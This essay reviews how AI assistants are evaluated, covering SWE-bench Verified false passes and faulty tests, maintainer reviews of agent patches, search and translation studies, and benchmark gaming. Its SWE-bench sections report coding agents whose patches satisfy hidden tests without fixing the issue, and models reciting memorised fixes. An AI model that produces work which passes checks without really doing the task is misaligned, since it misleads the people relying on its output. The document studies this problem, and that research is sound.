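# Complementing automated benchmarks with human-expert trials in the evaluation of AI assistants

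## What benchmarks, expert trials and user studies measure

AI assistants are programs built on large language models (LLMs) that answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. The firms that make them and the firms choosing which to buy compare them mostly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers can run on many models. Usually an automated grader, a program that works without a person, scores the outputs. For a multiple-choice exam it compares a letter with an answer key, and for code it runs software tests. Essays and legal memos have no such key, so some benchmarks instead use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, as human graders also do.

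In an expert trial, people skilled in a field use an assistant or grade its work by their own professional standard. A user study records what people do, achieve and report when they use an assistant. Some studies are both, such as a trial of programmers working with a coding assistant. Here, user experience means how well an assistant serves the person using it, including results as well as satisfaction.

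A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures, and predictive validity to the degree that its scores predict a later outcome that matters. A written driving exam, for example, might measure knowledge of the traffic rules very well but predict accidents badly.

### One coding task, from bug report to pass mark

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task started as an issue (a report or request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub) that the project's developers later resolved, so it comes with a real problem, a human solution and a set of tests.

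One of the tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 crashed the program whenever SymPy's automatic evaluation of expressions was off. The crash produced an error about imaginary coordinates, though neither number was imaginary. A model attempting the task receives this report and the SymPy code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of edits to the code).

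OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark grades a model's patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model isn't shown. The "fail to pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The "pass to pass" tests pass both before and after the real fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken existing features. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

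A coding agent called CodeStory passed the SymPy task with a patch that made SymPy check for imaginary coordinates only when automatic evaluation is on. This stopped the crash, but it also removed the check when evaluation is off. The underlying bug was that, with evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true, whatever the number. SymPy's developers fixed this by checking explicitly whether the imaginary part was non-zero. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) generated another test, which tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. The developers' version correctly prevents this, but CodeStory's version creates the point. CodeStory's patch is a false pass, meaning an output that the automated grader accepts and a qualified person rejects.

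Wang and colleagues examined the passing patches of three agents to find out how common false passes were. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they made their fix. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests that might tell an agent's patch from the human one, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently in at least one case. A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, so the researchers checked 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct, but could not settle the other 51, even with the issue, the human fix and the test results in front of them. They estimate that about 11% of passes were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. The true figure may be higher, because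 the estimate counts only the certain cases. The agents date from early 2025 or before, so the rate may not apply to current ones.

The tests can also reject correct solutions. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a model that solves the problem under any other name fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model could not solve reliably. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had put the share of faulty tasks at 5–10% after inspecting 40 unsolved ones, so closer review by more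 people found more faults. OpenAI also found that leading models could recite some of the original fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting the score. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the new tasks were also broken.

Even with flawless tests, a pass shows only that certain code ran and gave certain results. It doesn't show whether a colleague could read the patch, whether the patch suits the way the project is organised, or how long somebody would need to check it. These things matter to software maintainers, who would decline to merge roughly half of the patches that pass, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

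### From a score to a satisfied user

Anyone who reads a benchmark score as a forecast of how useful an assistant will be is relying on a chain of four claims:

1. The grader accepts the output.
2. An expert would accept it.
3. A person achieves more with it.
4. The person is satisfied.

An assistant can succeed on any of these measures and fail on the next. CodeStory's SymPy patch satisfied the grader but should not satisfy an expert. An expert may approve a correct patch that saves a programmer no time because checking it takes as long as writing it would have. Users may get more done without feeling better served, or be satisfied with a wrong answer. An assistant can also fail on an earlier measure and succeed on a later one. For example, a rough draft that no expert would sign may still save someone an afternoon of work.

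Benchmarks measure only whether the grader accepts the output. Expert grading of finished work shows whether a professional would accept it. To learn whether an assistant helps people achieve more, researchers have to watch them work with it and compare the results with those achieved without it. To learn whether people are satisfied, researchers have to ask them or study what they do next. Inferring one of these findings from another requires further evidence.

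The construct validity of SWE-bench Verified depends on what its scores are taken to show. Brand and Denain regard a near-perfect score as strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues in Python projects by itself. That seems fair, allowing for the faulty tests and memorised fixes. The benchmark is a much weaker measure of software engineering in general, because its coverage (the share of real tasks, qualities, users and ways of interacting that a test samples) is narrow. Its predictive validity for a programmer's working day is a separate question that checking the tests cannot settle.

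### Earlier evidence from search engines and translation

Search engine researchers faced this problem long before language models. Their standard method, batch evaluation, is effectively a benchmark. They run a fixed list of queries, compare the results with documents that assessors have judged relevant, and compute a metric. One common metric, average precision, is calculated by finding the share of results so far that are relevant at each position where a relevant document appears, then averaging those shares over all the relevant documents, with zero for any the engine missed. It ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the list. Scholer (2012) contrasts batch evaluation with user evaluation, which gives people search tasks and measures how long they take, whether they succeed, and how satisfied they are.

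In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), Hersh, Turpin and colleagues compared automated batch tests of search with trials by users. They chose the ranking formula that did best in batch tests, with an average precision 81% above a standard baseline, and had 24 librarians and graduate students search with both. Overall, searchers found 39% of the possible answers with the better formula and 33% with the baseline. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from one topic, which asked for as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar. On another topic, countries with falling birth rates, the better formula more than quadrupled average precision, but searchers did no better with it.

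The study had only six topics, a limit that Hersh and colleagues acknowledged. On these new topics the batch advantage had shrunk to 17.6%, while the searchers' gain, significant or not, was 18.2%, so a larger trial might well have found that the two methods agreed.

Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, repeated the comparison with factual questions. The two search engines had average precision of 0.27 and 0.35, but the 24 participants again showed no significant gain from the better one. Those on the weaker engine compensated by submitting about three times as many queries, extra work that a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

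Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, in *The Good and the Bad System* (2008), suspected that the earlier experiments had used too few topics. For each of 56 topics, they gave people the best and the worst of three engines, so that average precision differed fourfold (0.20 against 0.05). This time the metric predicted what users achieved. With the better engine, the 56 participants saved about 3.4 relevant documents per topic instead of 2.2, found the first one sooner and were more satisfied. But the advantage in documents saved was no longer significant on the 14 topics where the engines differed least in relative terms, by about 30%, which is almost exactly the gap Turpin and Hersh had tested.

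The laboratory metric worked for large differences but gave little guidance on small ones, at least in samples of this size. Buyers of AI assistants often have to choose between products only a few points apart. Satisfaction was even harder to predict. On the 14 topics with the widest absolute gap between engines, people saved 5.0 documents instead of 3.2 but did not report significantly greater satisfaction.

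In machine translation, the results of human evaluation can also depend on who does the judging. WMT, a regular evaluation campaign for translation systems, had used crowd workers, people hired online for short tasks. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators labelled the errors in output from the 2020 campaign under a scheme called MQM. Their judgments correlated poorly with those of the crowd workers and ranked the systems quite differently. They also showed a large gap in quality between human and machine translations, which the crowd workers' ratings did not. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) offers a likely reason. It cites an earlier comparison covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers rated machine output higher than professionals did and corrected very little of it, perhaps because people without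 training in translation miss subtle differences.

Experts do not always notice more than other raters. Professionals who used simpler rating methods also missed the large gap, so the error scheme mattered as much as the expertise. Human judgement does not always beat automatic scoring either, since many automatic metrics already outperformed the crowd workers.

### What the methods cost

Benchmarks are popular partly because running an existing one takes little besides computing time. To pick tasks for its audit, OpenAI drew on 64 runs of o3, which over 500 tasks come to 32,000 graded patches, more than any panel of engineers could read. Benchmarks also give every model the same problems and hold every patch to the same standard, which makes it possible to track progress from one version to the next.

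The comparison is valid only if everything around the model also stays the same. A coding model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, and OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench depending on the scaffold. Building a good benchmark also takes a lot of work. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks. Three people labelled each task, and their labels ruled out 68.3% of them.

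Most of the human work behind a benchmark is done once, when it is built, but human trials require new work for each comparison. The search experiment of Hersh and colleagues took three and a half hours per participant, or 84 hours in total for 144 searches on six topics. Because they take so much time, such trials tend to be small, and small trials easily miss modest effects. Collecting data from people can also be slow. For *It's Not Under the Lamppost*, Doran and Dahl (2024) held 17 one-hour workshops over about 18 months, in which volunteers probed voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. The workshops produced 845 test queries, and the two researchers scored every response themselves. ChatGPT and Google's Bard became widely available only after the first round of collection, so the researchers had to put all the queries to those systems afterwards.

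Expert grading needs people who are harder to find. OpenAI points to GDPval, a set of tasks written by professionals in which trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole, and calls the approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar, who run evaluations professionally, suggest dividing the work by stage, as designers of other software do. People would first probe a product in an open-ended way to find out how it fails, and benchmarks would come later, once its makers know what to measure and why.

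## Why a benchmark score can fail to track user experience

Even a benchmark with no faulty tests or leaked answers could be a poor guide to how well an assistant serves people, because any benchmark covers only some of what people use the assistant for. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They object to treating a finite, specific set of tasks as a measure of general ability, though they don't deny that benchmarks are useful.

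### Four gaps in coverage

An office manager might ask an assistant to shorten a report for her company's board. A benchmark could fail to measure what matters to her because of its tasks, the qualities it scores, the way it has the model interact, or the users it leaves out.

A benchmark may not include the tasks a user needs help with, such as editing. The project *AI Agents for Human Work* matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to 1,016 US occupations. Programming and maths-heavy tasks dominated. Few tasks involved management or legal work, although much of the economy's labour and capital goes into such fields.

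A benchmark with editing tasks may score only some of the qualities a user cares about. If the task is to shorten a document for a board, a grader might check that the short version keeps the right figures, but not whether its tone suits the board or how long the user would need to check it. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) reviewed 19 benchmarks that AI companies report and found none that directly measured the time or effort an assistant saves its user.

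Many benchmarks also pose one complete question and grade one answer. The manager may start with a vague request and work out what she wants only when she sees a draft. The assistant could help her by asking what the board already knew, but a single-question test gives no credit for asking. How people use an assistant can also determine whether it helps or harms. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when they used a language model to get feedback on their own drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the main content, because its text anchored their thinking.

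That result also depended on who was writing, and a test without people cannot reveal such differences. Some users phrase requests better than others or notice mistakes sooner. Kulveit and colleagues consider people's skill at working with AI especially important to measure, since it could distort any comparison that doesn't account for it.

### Why easily graded tasks dominate

A program can easily check a maths answer, but a person has to judge a summary of a report. Miller and Tang class coding help and looking up facts as objective, meaning that graders can often automate the scoring, and summarising and writing as subjective. Benchmarks are plentiful for objective tasks but scarce for subjective ones. Convenience also affects the choice of tasks within a subject. Most of the coding benchmarks they reviewed use only Python, and several knowledge tests are multiple-choice, which is not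 how people normally ask an assistant questions.

Ease of grading can only partly explain which tasks get benchmarks. Converting a reference list from one citation style to another has a checkable answer, yet Miller and Tang found no widely used benchmark for that kind of work either. They also blame the field's interest in measuring intelligence, which makes exams and puzzles seem more important than formatting.

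Publicity probably adds to the imbalance. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that companies' press releases and blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where model builders establish how good their models are. The companies choose which benchmarks to highlight there, so they can leave out the ones on which their models do badly.

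The range of tasks that benchmarks cover is improving. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review three newer benchmarks of non-coding digital work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. These benchmarks would therefore still leave out vague requests like the office manager's.

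### How the weights can change the winner

A benchmark score is often an average over several types of task, which gives each type a weight, whether or not anybody chose it deliberately. Let q be the quality of a model's work on one type of task, from 0 to 1, and w the weight of that type. With three types, the score is

score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃

where the weights add up to 1. Replacing the benchmark's weights with each type's share of actual usage gives the average quality that users receive. The figures in this example are invented:

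| | Editing | Information | Coding | Benchmark score | Usage-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark weight | 10% | 20% | 70% | | |
| Share of usage | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.715 | 0.745 |

For model A, the benchmark score is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.83, and the usage-weighted score is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.66. Every individual measurement is correct, yet A scores well above B on the benchmark while B is clearly better in use. This happens because A's large advantage is in coding, which makes up most of the benchmark but little of the usage.

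The better model depends on the buyer's mix of requests. If editing requests stay twice as common as information requests, model A becomes the better choice once coding exceeds about 37% of all requests. A software company might therefore do well to follow the benchmark, but a law firm should not.

The weights make no difference when one model is better at every type of task. If A were better than B at all three, no set of weights could put B ahead, so even a narrow benchmark can be enough to identify the best model. Miller and Tang found something close to this in May 2025, when they compared leading models on one benchmark for each of four uses. Google's Gemini 2.5 came first on three and second on the other, so most buyers who cared about those four uses would have picked it whatever their priorities.

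Reweighting a benchmark's tasks to match how often users do them corrects only the difference in task mix. If the editing score comes from a grader that ignores tone, or from a test with no follow-up questions, the reweighted total has the same defect.

### What people ask for and what benchmarks contain

To find out what people use assistants for, Miller and Tang began with a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. They took the job tasks on which ChatGPT could halve the time needed and sorted them into six kinds of help. They then examined over four million Claude prompts that Anthropic had matched to a US government list of job tasks. The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of all prompts. Miller and Tang labelled each of these tasks by hand with one or more of the six kinds of help, then looked for benchmarks that tested those kinds of help.

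| Kind of help | Share of usage in the top 100 tasks | Closest benchmarks found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generation (writing new content) | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena's creative writing section, WritingBench |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | MRCR, FACTS Grounding |
| Data structuring (such as formatting references) | 4.0% | None |

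The paper's search found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work, the second most common use. In *What are people actually doing with AI?*, a University of Sydney summary for general readers, Miller makes the less cautious claim that no existing benchmark tests it.

The 58.9% of usage that involves reviewing work includes more than feedback on people's writing. The shares overlap because one task can involve several kinds of help. Modifying software to correct errors, for example, counts as both technical assistance and reviewing work. Those two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of usage, or about two-fifths of all reviewing, must fall under both. Some of that overlap is debugging, which SWE-bench Verified tests. There is still a gap for proofreading and editorial advice, but its size is unknown.

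Technical assistance was also the most common use in these figures, which gives some support to coding benchmarks. However, the ranking might change if one counted people instead of prompts. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of employees who used AI at work had non-technical jobs. They suggest that programmers send many prompts during one task while other users send fewer, more varied ones, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, a benchmark weighted by prompts would serve the heaviest users well but most users rather badly. The prompts also come from a single company's assistant, in 2025 or earlier, so the shares may be quite different for other products or today.

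### What training towards a score does to its meaning

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people compete to improve it. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful benchmarks.

In the invented example, suppose the developer of model B can raise its quality on one type of task by 0.20. Improving coding would add 0.14 to the benchmark score but only 0.02 to the usage-weighted score, while improving editing would add 0.02 to the benchmark score and 0.12 to the usage-weighted score. A developer who wants the highest benchmark score is likely to choose coding. The improvement would be real, but the benchmark score would rise seven times as much as the benefit to users.

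*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this kind of preparation from training on the test data, where the model has already seen the questions. "Training on the test task" means using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, which the paper does not consider malpractice. It still confounds comparisons, because a gap between two models may come from better preparation instead of greater ability. Developers who release a model later also have what Miller and Tang call a "recency advantage", because the scores to beat are public. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, competitors launched a series of models that beat their predecessors' scores, often by only one or two percentage points.

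Uneven preparation can make benchmarks disagree about which models are better. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning (further training) each model on the same examples for each benchmark. Average agreement between the rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average put the same model ahead in about 76% of pairs of models before the extra training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

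Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in preparation, at least for fairly small models like these and mostly multiple-choice tests. Testing models after equal preparation helps show how good each could become, which a company would want to know if it planned to fine-tune one on its own data. But most users, like the office manager, need to know how well the assistant works as released, including any uneven preparation. Zhang and colleagues agree that testing models as they are remains useful for judging performance in deployment.

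### Why a good ranking may not predict failures

Ranking models correctly takes less information than predicting how well each will perform. If every model scored 20 points lower on real work than on a benchmark, the benchmark would rank them perfectly but overstate the performance of each. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes a similar pattern among image classifiers in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Their ranking largely carried over from one set of images to another, but their accuracy figures did not, even when the sets were similar.

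Forecasting which tasks will fail is harder still. Two models that each pass 90 tasks out of 100 get the same score whether they fail the same ten tasks or ten different ones. Averages also hide weak areas. If the quality figures in the invented example are the share of tasks done acceptably, model A fails 17% of the benchmark but 40% of the editing tasks. The office manager could see this if results were published by task type. *Measuring what Matters (2025)* recommends that benchmark makers conduct an error analysis, which can expose such patterns. But she couldn't tell from a 40% failure rate whether this draft had dropped an important figure.

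People have to decide when to check an assistant's work. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others showing that maximising a model's accuracy alone can make a human-AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong. A somewhat weaker model with obvious limits could be more useful, since its users would know which answers to distrust.

### Hardt's case for repairing benchmarks

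Hardt's article opens with the complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases, and give results that fail to transfer to the real world. "All of this is true," he writes, but he argues that benchmarks have worked anyway. The main example in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) is ImageNet, an image classification benchmark on which a neural network beat other methods by a wide margin in 2012 and started the deep learning boom.

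Model rankings on machine learning benchmarks have held up even though researchers put the test data online and competed over it for years. Under the usual rules of statistics, researchers should keep test data locked away so that they don't gradually tailor their models to it. Models still ranked in largely the same order on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny pictures. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it, the ranking was the same. Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

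He thinks language models have disrupted this. Only the developer knows what a model trained on, a problem that equal fine-tuning addresses. Benchmarks now also combine many tasks into one ranking, and voting theory shows that there is no perfect way to do this. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes.

Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats B on two tasks and loses on one, so it leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Anyone combining automated scores with expert grades faces similar choices about how to aggregate results.

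Lastly, models are starting to outperform the people who evaluate them. LLM judges, the obvious alternative, favour their own output. Statisticians can correct for this bias using a few human labels, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Hardt's group proved that progress can stall after a few rounds of making tests harder as models improve, as its page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* explains.

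Equal preparation is the best-supported of these repairs. The other two problems remain open, and Hardt himself says the field got away with neglecting its methods "mostly by sheer luck". The historical record supports his position. For decades, researchers used crude tests that anyone could run to identify better methods, and trials with people have no comparable record of driving progress in AI.

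### The case for testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues fear that the usual benchmarks push AI towards replacing people. Researchers usually call a problem solved once a system working alone outperforms people. Developers aim for the tests that bring recognition, so they build systems that do a person's task instead of helping the person do it better. Economists distinguish between technology that complements workers, which tends to raise their productivity and can raise wages, and technology that replaces them, which can push wages down.

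They also argue that tests of a model alone neglect abilities a good colleague needs, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty, adapting to what the other person knows, and helping them learn. Labs already take the human into account in one area. When labs test whether a model could help somebody design a bioweapon, they are in effect evaluating a person and an AI together, and a test of the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger.

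The claim about skills seems to me stronger than the one about the economy. A test cannot reward good questions if it gives no chance to ask them. But benchmarks are only one influence on what companies build, and companies would have commercial reasons to automate work whichever tests researchers published.

Kulveit and colleagues do not want to abandon standalone benchmarks. They propose three tiers: cheap benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users and other substitutes while developers refine a design, and trials with real people for systems close to release. For a first benchmark, they suggest giving programmers real issues from GitHub under four conditions:

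- a person working alone
- an AI working alone
- a person and an AI working together in real time
- a person and an AI taking turns separately

Researchers would record how many issues each group resolved, the quality of the code and the time taken. They would also check whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would then compare how well participants solved problems unaided before and after the session, which would show whether a tool that did well on the usual measures by speeding people up was also eroding their skills.

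The obvious objections to human trials are their cost and the noise that comes from differences in people's skill and motivation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that shared platforms could spread the cost, and that having the same people work under several conditions reduces the noise. They concede that it is harder to measure trust or mental effort at scale, because psychologists' reliable methods need surveys or trained observers, which would not be practical for a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote submissions. Researchers would have to infer trust and effort from activity logs, and first show that those inferences are valid. The proposal is reasonable, but it is only a design and does not show that such a benchmark would work.

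### Where the two positions part

Hardt accepts that benchmark results often fail to transfer to the real world, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that some systems, such as self-driving cars, need rigorous testing on their own. They disagree about what a test should compare. Hardt's repairs are meant to rank models more fairly. For Kulveit and colleagues, even a perfectly fair ranking of models working alone would not measure what matters most, which is how much more a person can achieve with each model.

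Part of this dispute is empirical. If the models that do best alone also help people most, a repaired benchmark would be enough for choosing an assistant, and far cheaper than a trial. The search engine experiments suggest that the two rankings may match when the difference between systems is large and diverge when it is small. Bansal's work suggests that they can also diverge when people can't tell which answers to trust. ChatBench offers a more direct test by having people answer benchmark questions with a chatbot's help.

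The rest of the dispute is about purpose, which no such experiment could settle. Even if both kinds of test ranked every model identically, Kulveit and colleagues could still object that celebrating how well models perform alone encourages developers to replace people. A lab deciding what to build next has to take a position on that objection, though a firm choosing between finished assistants can set it aside.

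## Experts grading finished work

Researchers can catch some of what benchmarks miss without watching anyone use an assistant, by asking experts who do the same work for a living whether they would accept its finished work from a colleague. But experts have their own tastes and disagree with one another, so a rejection means little until researchers know how often the same experts reject work by people.

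### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, four active software maintainers reviewed patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Pull requests (PRs) are proposed changes to a software project, and its maintainers decide which ones to merge into the main code. Two of the reviewers maintain scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents' test scores on these 95 were close to their scores on the whole benchmark, so the sample was not unusually easy or hard.

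Five models had attempted the tasks: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the 265 model patches that passed the benchmark's tests, 31 that failed, and 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The researchers did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and split the reviews into batches so that no batch contained two solutions to the same issue.

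Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. However, they did not have the usual continuous integration, the software that automatically runs tests and style checks on each proposed change. They also agreed to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This favoured the agents, since a project would normally expect new code to come with tests.

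### Adjusting for the human patches that maintainers rejected

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged every one of them. Anyone who looked only at the AI patches would have blamed the agents for all the rejections, including those that a good human patch might equally have received. The researchers therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by the human one:

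adjusted rate = raw rate ÷ human baseline = 34% ÷ 68% = 50%

An agent that produced an acceptable patch for 34% of the issues would get an adjusted score of 50%, meaning its patches passed the review half as often as the human patches did. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

After the adjustment, the agents scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The estimate that maintainers would decline roughly half of the passing patches is based on the adjusted gap, so it already allows for their strictness towards people.

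Dividing by 68% makes sense if the maintainers' rejections of human patches were mostly noise, so that a different reviewer, or the same one on another day, might have accepted them. Their progress ratings support this. They judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of human patches to be at least 80% of the way there, so their objections were mostly about finishing touches. When the researchers instead counted any patch with more than 80% progress as a success, the agents' scores were again about half of their test scores.

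The baseline may be too high, however, because maintainers could have recognised some human patches from their own projects and approved them for that reason. If so, the agents' adjusted scores should be higher. The 68% baseline is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so a raw score of 34% could correspond to an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. The study's published error margins leave out this uncertainty. Even a baseline of 55% would leave an average gap of more than 15 points between the tests and the maintainers.

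The calculation also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failing patches were included to check this assumption. They covered 27 issues, and only one of those issues had a failing patch that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but it covered only tasks that o3 could not solve reliably, where one would expect to find them.

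### What the maintainers objected to

Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke something elsewhere in the project. The tests had missed these faults in the program's behavior. The remaining complaints were about code quality, for instance that a patch was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, and better tests would not have caught most of these.

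The mix of complaints changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. Maintainers accepted hardly any more of Claude Opus 4's work than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues and 3.7 Sonnet on 51. Many of the attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them with poor code. A buyer who saw only the test results would probably have overestimated the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more issues than Opus 4 and improved mostly in code quality.

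GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, one more than Opus 4, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weakest of the five models, also had the lowest test score, passing on only 30 issues. As in the search engine experiments, the automated scores reliably matched human judgement only when the differences between them were large.

### Is the gap growing?

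Newer models did better with both the tests and the maintainers, but their test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster. If that continued, the benchmark would overstate the agents' progress as well as their ability. The evidence for this difference is weak because the standard error is 5.5 points, which makes it statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

The difference in growth rates also depends heavily on which models and projects are included. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five models that did not set a new state of the art on release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the direction reverses, and acceptance by maintainers rises 12.1 points a year faster than test scores. The gap in level is much more robust, since it appears in all three projects.

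### One attempt, no feedback and older models

An agent in this study submitted one patch and received no feedback on it. Human programmers usually revise a first version after getting comments, so the 47 merged patches were finished work, while the agents' patches were first drafts. The changes a maintainer requests often take only minutes to make. The researchers therefore do not claim that the agents cannot write mergeable code, and they think better prompting could solve many of the problems. Their result shows that it would be misleading to read a score of 60% as meaning that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues unaided.

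The effect of lacking continuous integration is harder to assess. Maintainers might have missed errors that automated checks would have flagged, or rejected patches for style faults that those checks would normally catch before review. The human patches went through the same process, so the adjustment should remove part of the effect.

The age of the models matters more. The newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and several generations have followed it. Code quality improved between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that at least some of the gap was already closing. The figure of one half describes 2024 and 2025 agents making small fixes (the average human patch in the sample changed about 17 lines), and applying it to a current model would require repeating the review.

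### An earlier study in which no patch was ready

The same research group had tried a smaller version of this in August 2025, with 18 tasks from its trial of experienced programmers, who had worked more slowly with AI than without it. The tasks had taken the programmers 1.3 hours on average. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool, both large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji built from several characters.

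An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points. The researchers then read 15 of its patches, chosen at random with one per task, and found that none could go into the project without substantial extra work. They excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

| Problem found | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
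|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or incorrect | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other code quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the core function, which the tests were meant to check, passing patches had about as many problems as failing ones. For these tasks, a pass was therefore almost no guide to the quality of the documentation, formatting or the agent's own tests. But only four patches passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points in the table. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain none about one time in 16.

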